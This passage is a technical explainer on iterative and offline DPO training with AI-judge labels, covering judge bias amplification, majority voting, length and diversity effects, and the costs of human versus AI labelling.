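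Iterative DPO needs such systems less because its loss has no probability-ratio weights on the samples and all responses in a round come from the same policy. Training therefore has to wait for a slow response at most three times in this budget. Updating the sampler after every batch of 128 pairs would require about 470 waits. *Humanline* (2025) also avoids sampling at every step, partly because of the cost.

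### When the judge's preferences become the target

A learned judge makes labels cheap, but the policy then learns the judge's preferences. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the judge's preference probabilities and people's. Suppose the judge's labels follow a reward of r\* + b, where b is the bias. With exact training and unlimited labels on every response, the result is

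π̃(y|x) ∝ π\*(y|x) · exp( b(x,y)/β ).

For example, people might choose the longer of two equally good responses half the time, while the judge chooses it 55% of the time. The difference in b is only 0.2, but at β = 0.05 it makes the longer response about 55 times as likely, relative to the other, as it should be. Better coverage can't correct this, because the formula already covers the case where the judge has labelled everything. Real differences in quality are amplified by the same factor, so the bias matters most between responses of similar quality.

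Using many votes per label reduces random error but can strengthen a bias. If the judge votes 32 times on the pair above and the developer discards ties, the majority favours the longer response about 74% of the time. DPO then fits a reward gap of about 1.06 instead of 0.2. Banerjee and colleagues' labelling judge gave its majority answer in 92% of votes on helpfulness and 88% on summaries. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that people would agree with it.

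They used a different judge, gpt-oss-20b, to measure win rates, and tested how often it agreed with people. It agreed with two annotators on 66–78% of comparisons, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summaries. The judge did about as well as a second person, but the test had only 50 comparisons per task, and both annotators had co-written the paper. Agreement rates also don't show whether the disagreements all go in one direction, which is what matters for training.

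Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses favours those the judge overrates. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the judge overrates the higher-scoring of two random responses by 0.13 and the highest-scoring of eight by 0.32. If the judge consistently overrates a feature, such as lists, the policy learns to produce it, and the same judge rewards it again in the next round.

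The textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier than AI labels but less biased. With n labels on two nearly equal responses, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is about 2/√n. A hundred human labels cost $130 and give a standard error of 0.2, which equals the AI labels' bias in the example. Collecting more AI labels does not reduce that bias. If AI labels cost one cent each, human labels therefore give the more accurate estimate of that gap only when the budget is above about $130.

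Banerjee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they spent equal amounts on human-labelled and AI-labelled data for offline DPO. AI-labelled data brought most of its gains within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. On helpfulness, models trained on human labels overtook those trained on AI labels only at $13,000, and only in two of the three model families. On summaries, they never did. A single 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic responses, and this may explain the plateau better than the judge's bias does.

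Human data can be badly biased too. The preferences in one of their datasets came from Reddit votes, which also depend on humour and visibility. Models trained on that dataset were worse than before training.

### Length, overfitting and diversity over repeated rounds

The damage measured over repeated rounds is mostly modest. Lanchantin and colleagues saw chat responses grow longer. Dong and colleagues used a length penalty, which shortened answers but had mixed effects on benchmark scores. REBEL's small decline after its third round may be due to overfitting to the judge or to chance.

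Offline training showed a larger decline. When Banerjee and colleagues raised the budget for AI-labelled helpfulness data to $1,000, enough for about 98,000 pairs, the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model fell from 87.6% to 79.4%. The share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Across their models trained on AI-labelled data, whenever the win rate changed by more than one point, this share moved in the opposite direction. A developer could track it between online rounds without using a judge. A rise in the share should prompt a fuller evaluation, but the share shouldn't be used to decide when to stop, because training may not be safe even when it is steady.

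Loss of diversity, which Lanchantin and colleagues saw in their mathematics runs, makes further rounds less useful. In the earlier three-response example with a moving reference, all eight samples for a prompt are identical about 75% of the time after three rounds, which leaves the developer with nothing to compare. Real responses are rarely identical, but near-copies give little more information than exact copies.

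Keeping the original reference prevents this collapse in the example. For synthetic data more generally, the textbook recommends mixing in human data, generating data with several models, and removing duplicates and poor responses. It says these measures largely prevent collapse, which it associates mainly with training on a single model's unfiltered output.

Mixing human and AI labels may not improve performance, though. Banerjee and colleagues spent $13,000 on mixed data, 95% to 99% of it on human labels. For Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, every mixture had a win rate between 52% and 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best purely synthetic run. These were single offline runs scored by win rate, so they don't show whether human labels would preserve diversity over several online rounds.

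### When a larger offline set is cheaper

Labelling a large offline batch from the starting model costs about as much as labelling the same number of pairs in rounds, because both need the same number of responses and judgements. With automatic labels, splitting a batch of 60,000 pairs into three rounds of 20,000 adds only two short interruptions, so there is little financial reason to prefer the single batch.

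Human annotation changes this calculation because it takes time. Three teams can label a batch of 60,000 in parallel, but annotators can't start the second round until the policy has trained on the first. A developer with a deadline may therefore do better with the larger offline set, which can also be reused for later models.

An offline set also saves the cost of generating responses when they already exist. Based on HyPO's timings, generating two fresh responses adds about $0.004 per pair. With human labels at $1.30, fresh responses recover that cost if they reduce the number of comparisons needed by 0.3%. The reduction has to be about 29% with 32-vote AI labels at $0.01, and about 93% with single-vote labels at $0.0003. If the old pairs already have suitable labels, the entire cost of an online method is extra, and only better results can justify it.

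More old data doesn't always help, however. *Skywork-Reward-V2* added 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set, and its reward model hardly improved. Performance rose steadily only when people verified some of the pairs and an automatic process used their judgments to filter the rest. To avoid wasted labels, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) chooses which responses to compare before a judge labels them. MetaAPO is a compromise for developers who already have a labelled set. It samples new responses only for selected prompts, which reduced its online annotation by 42%.
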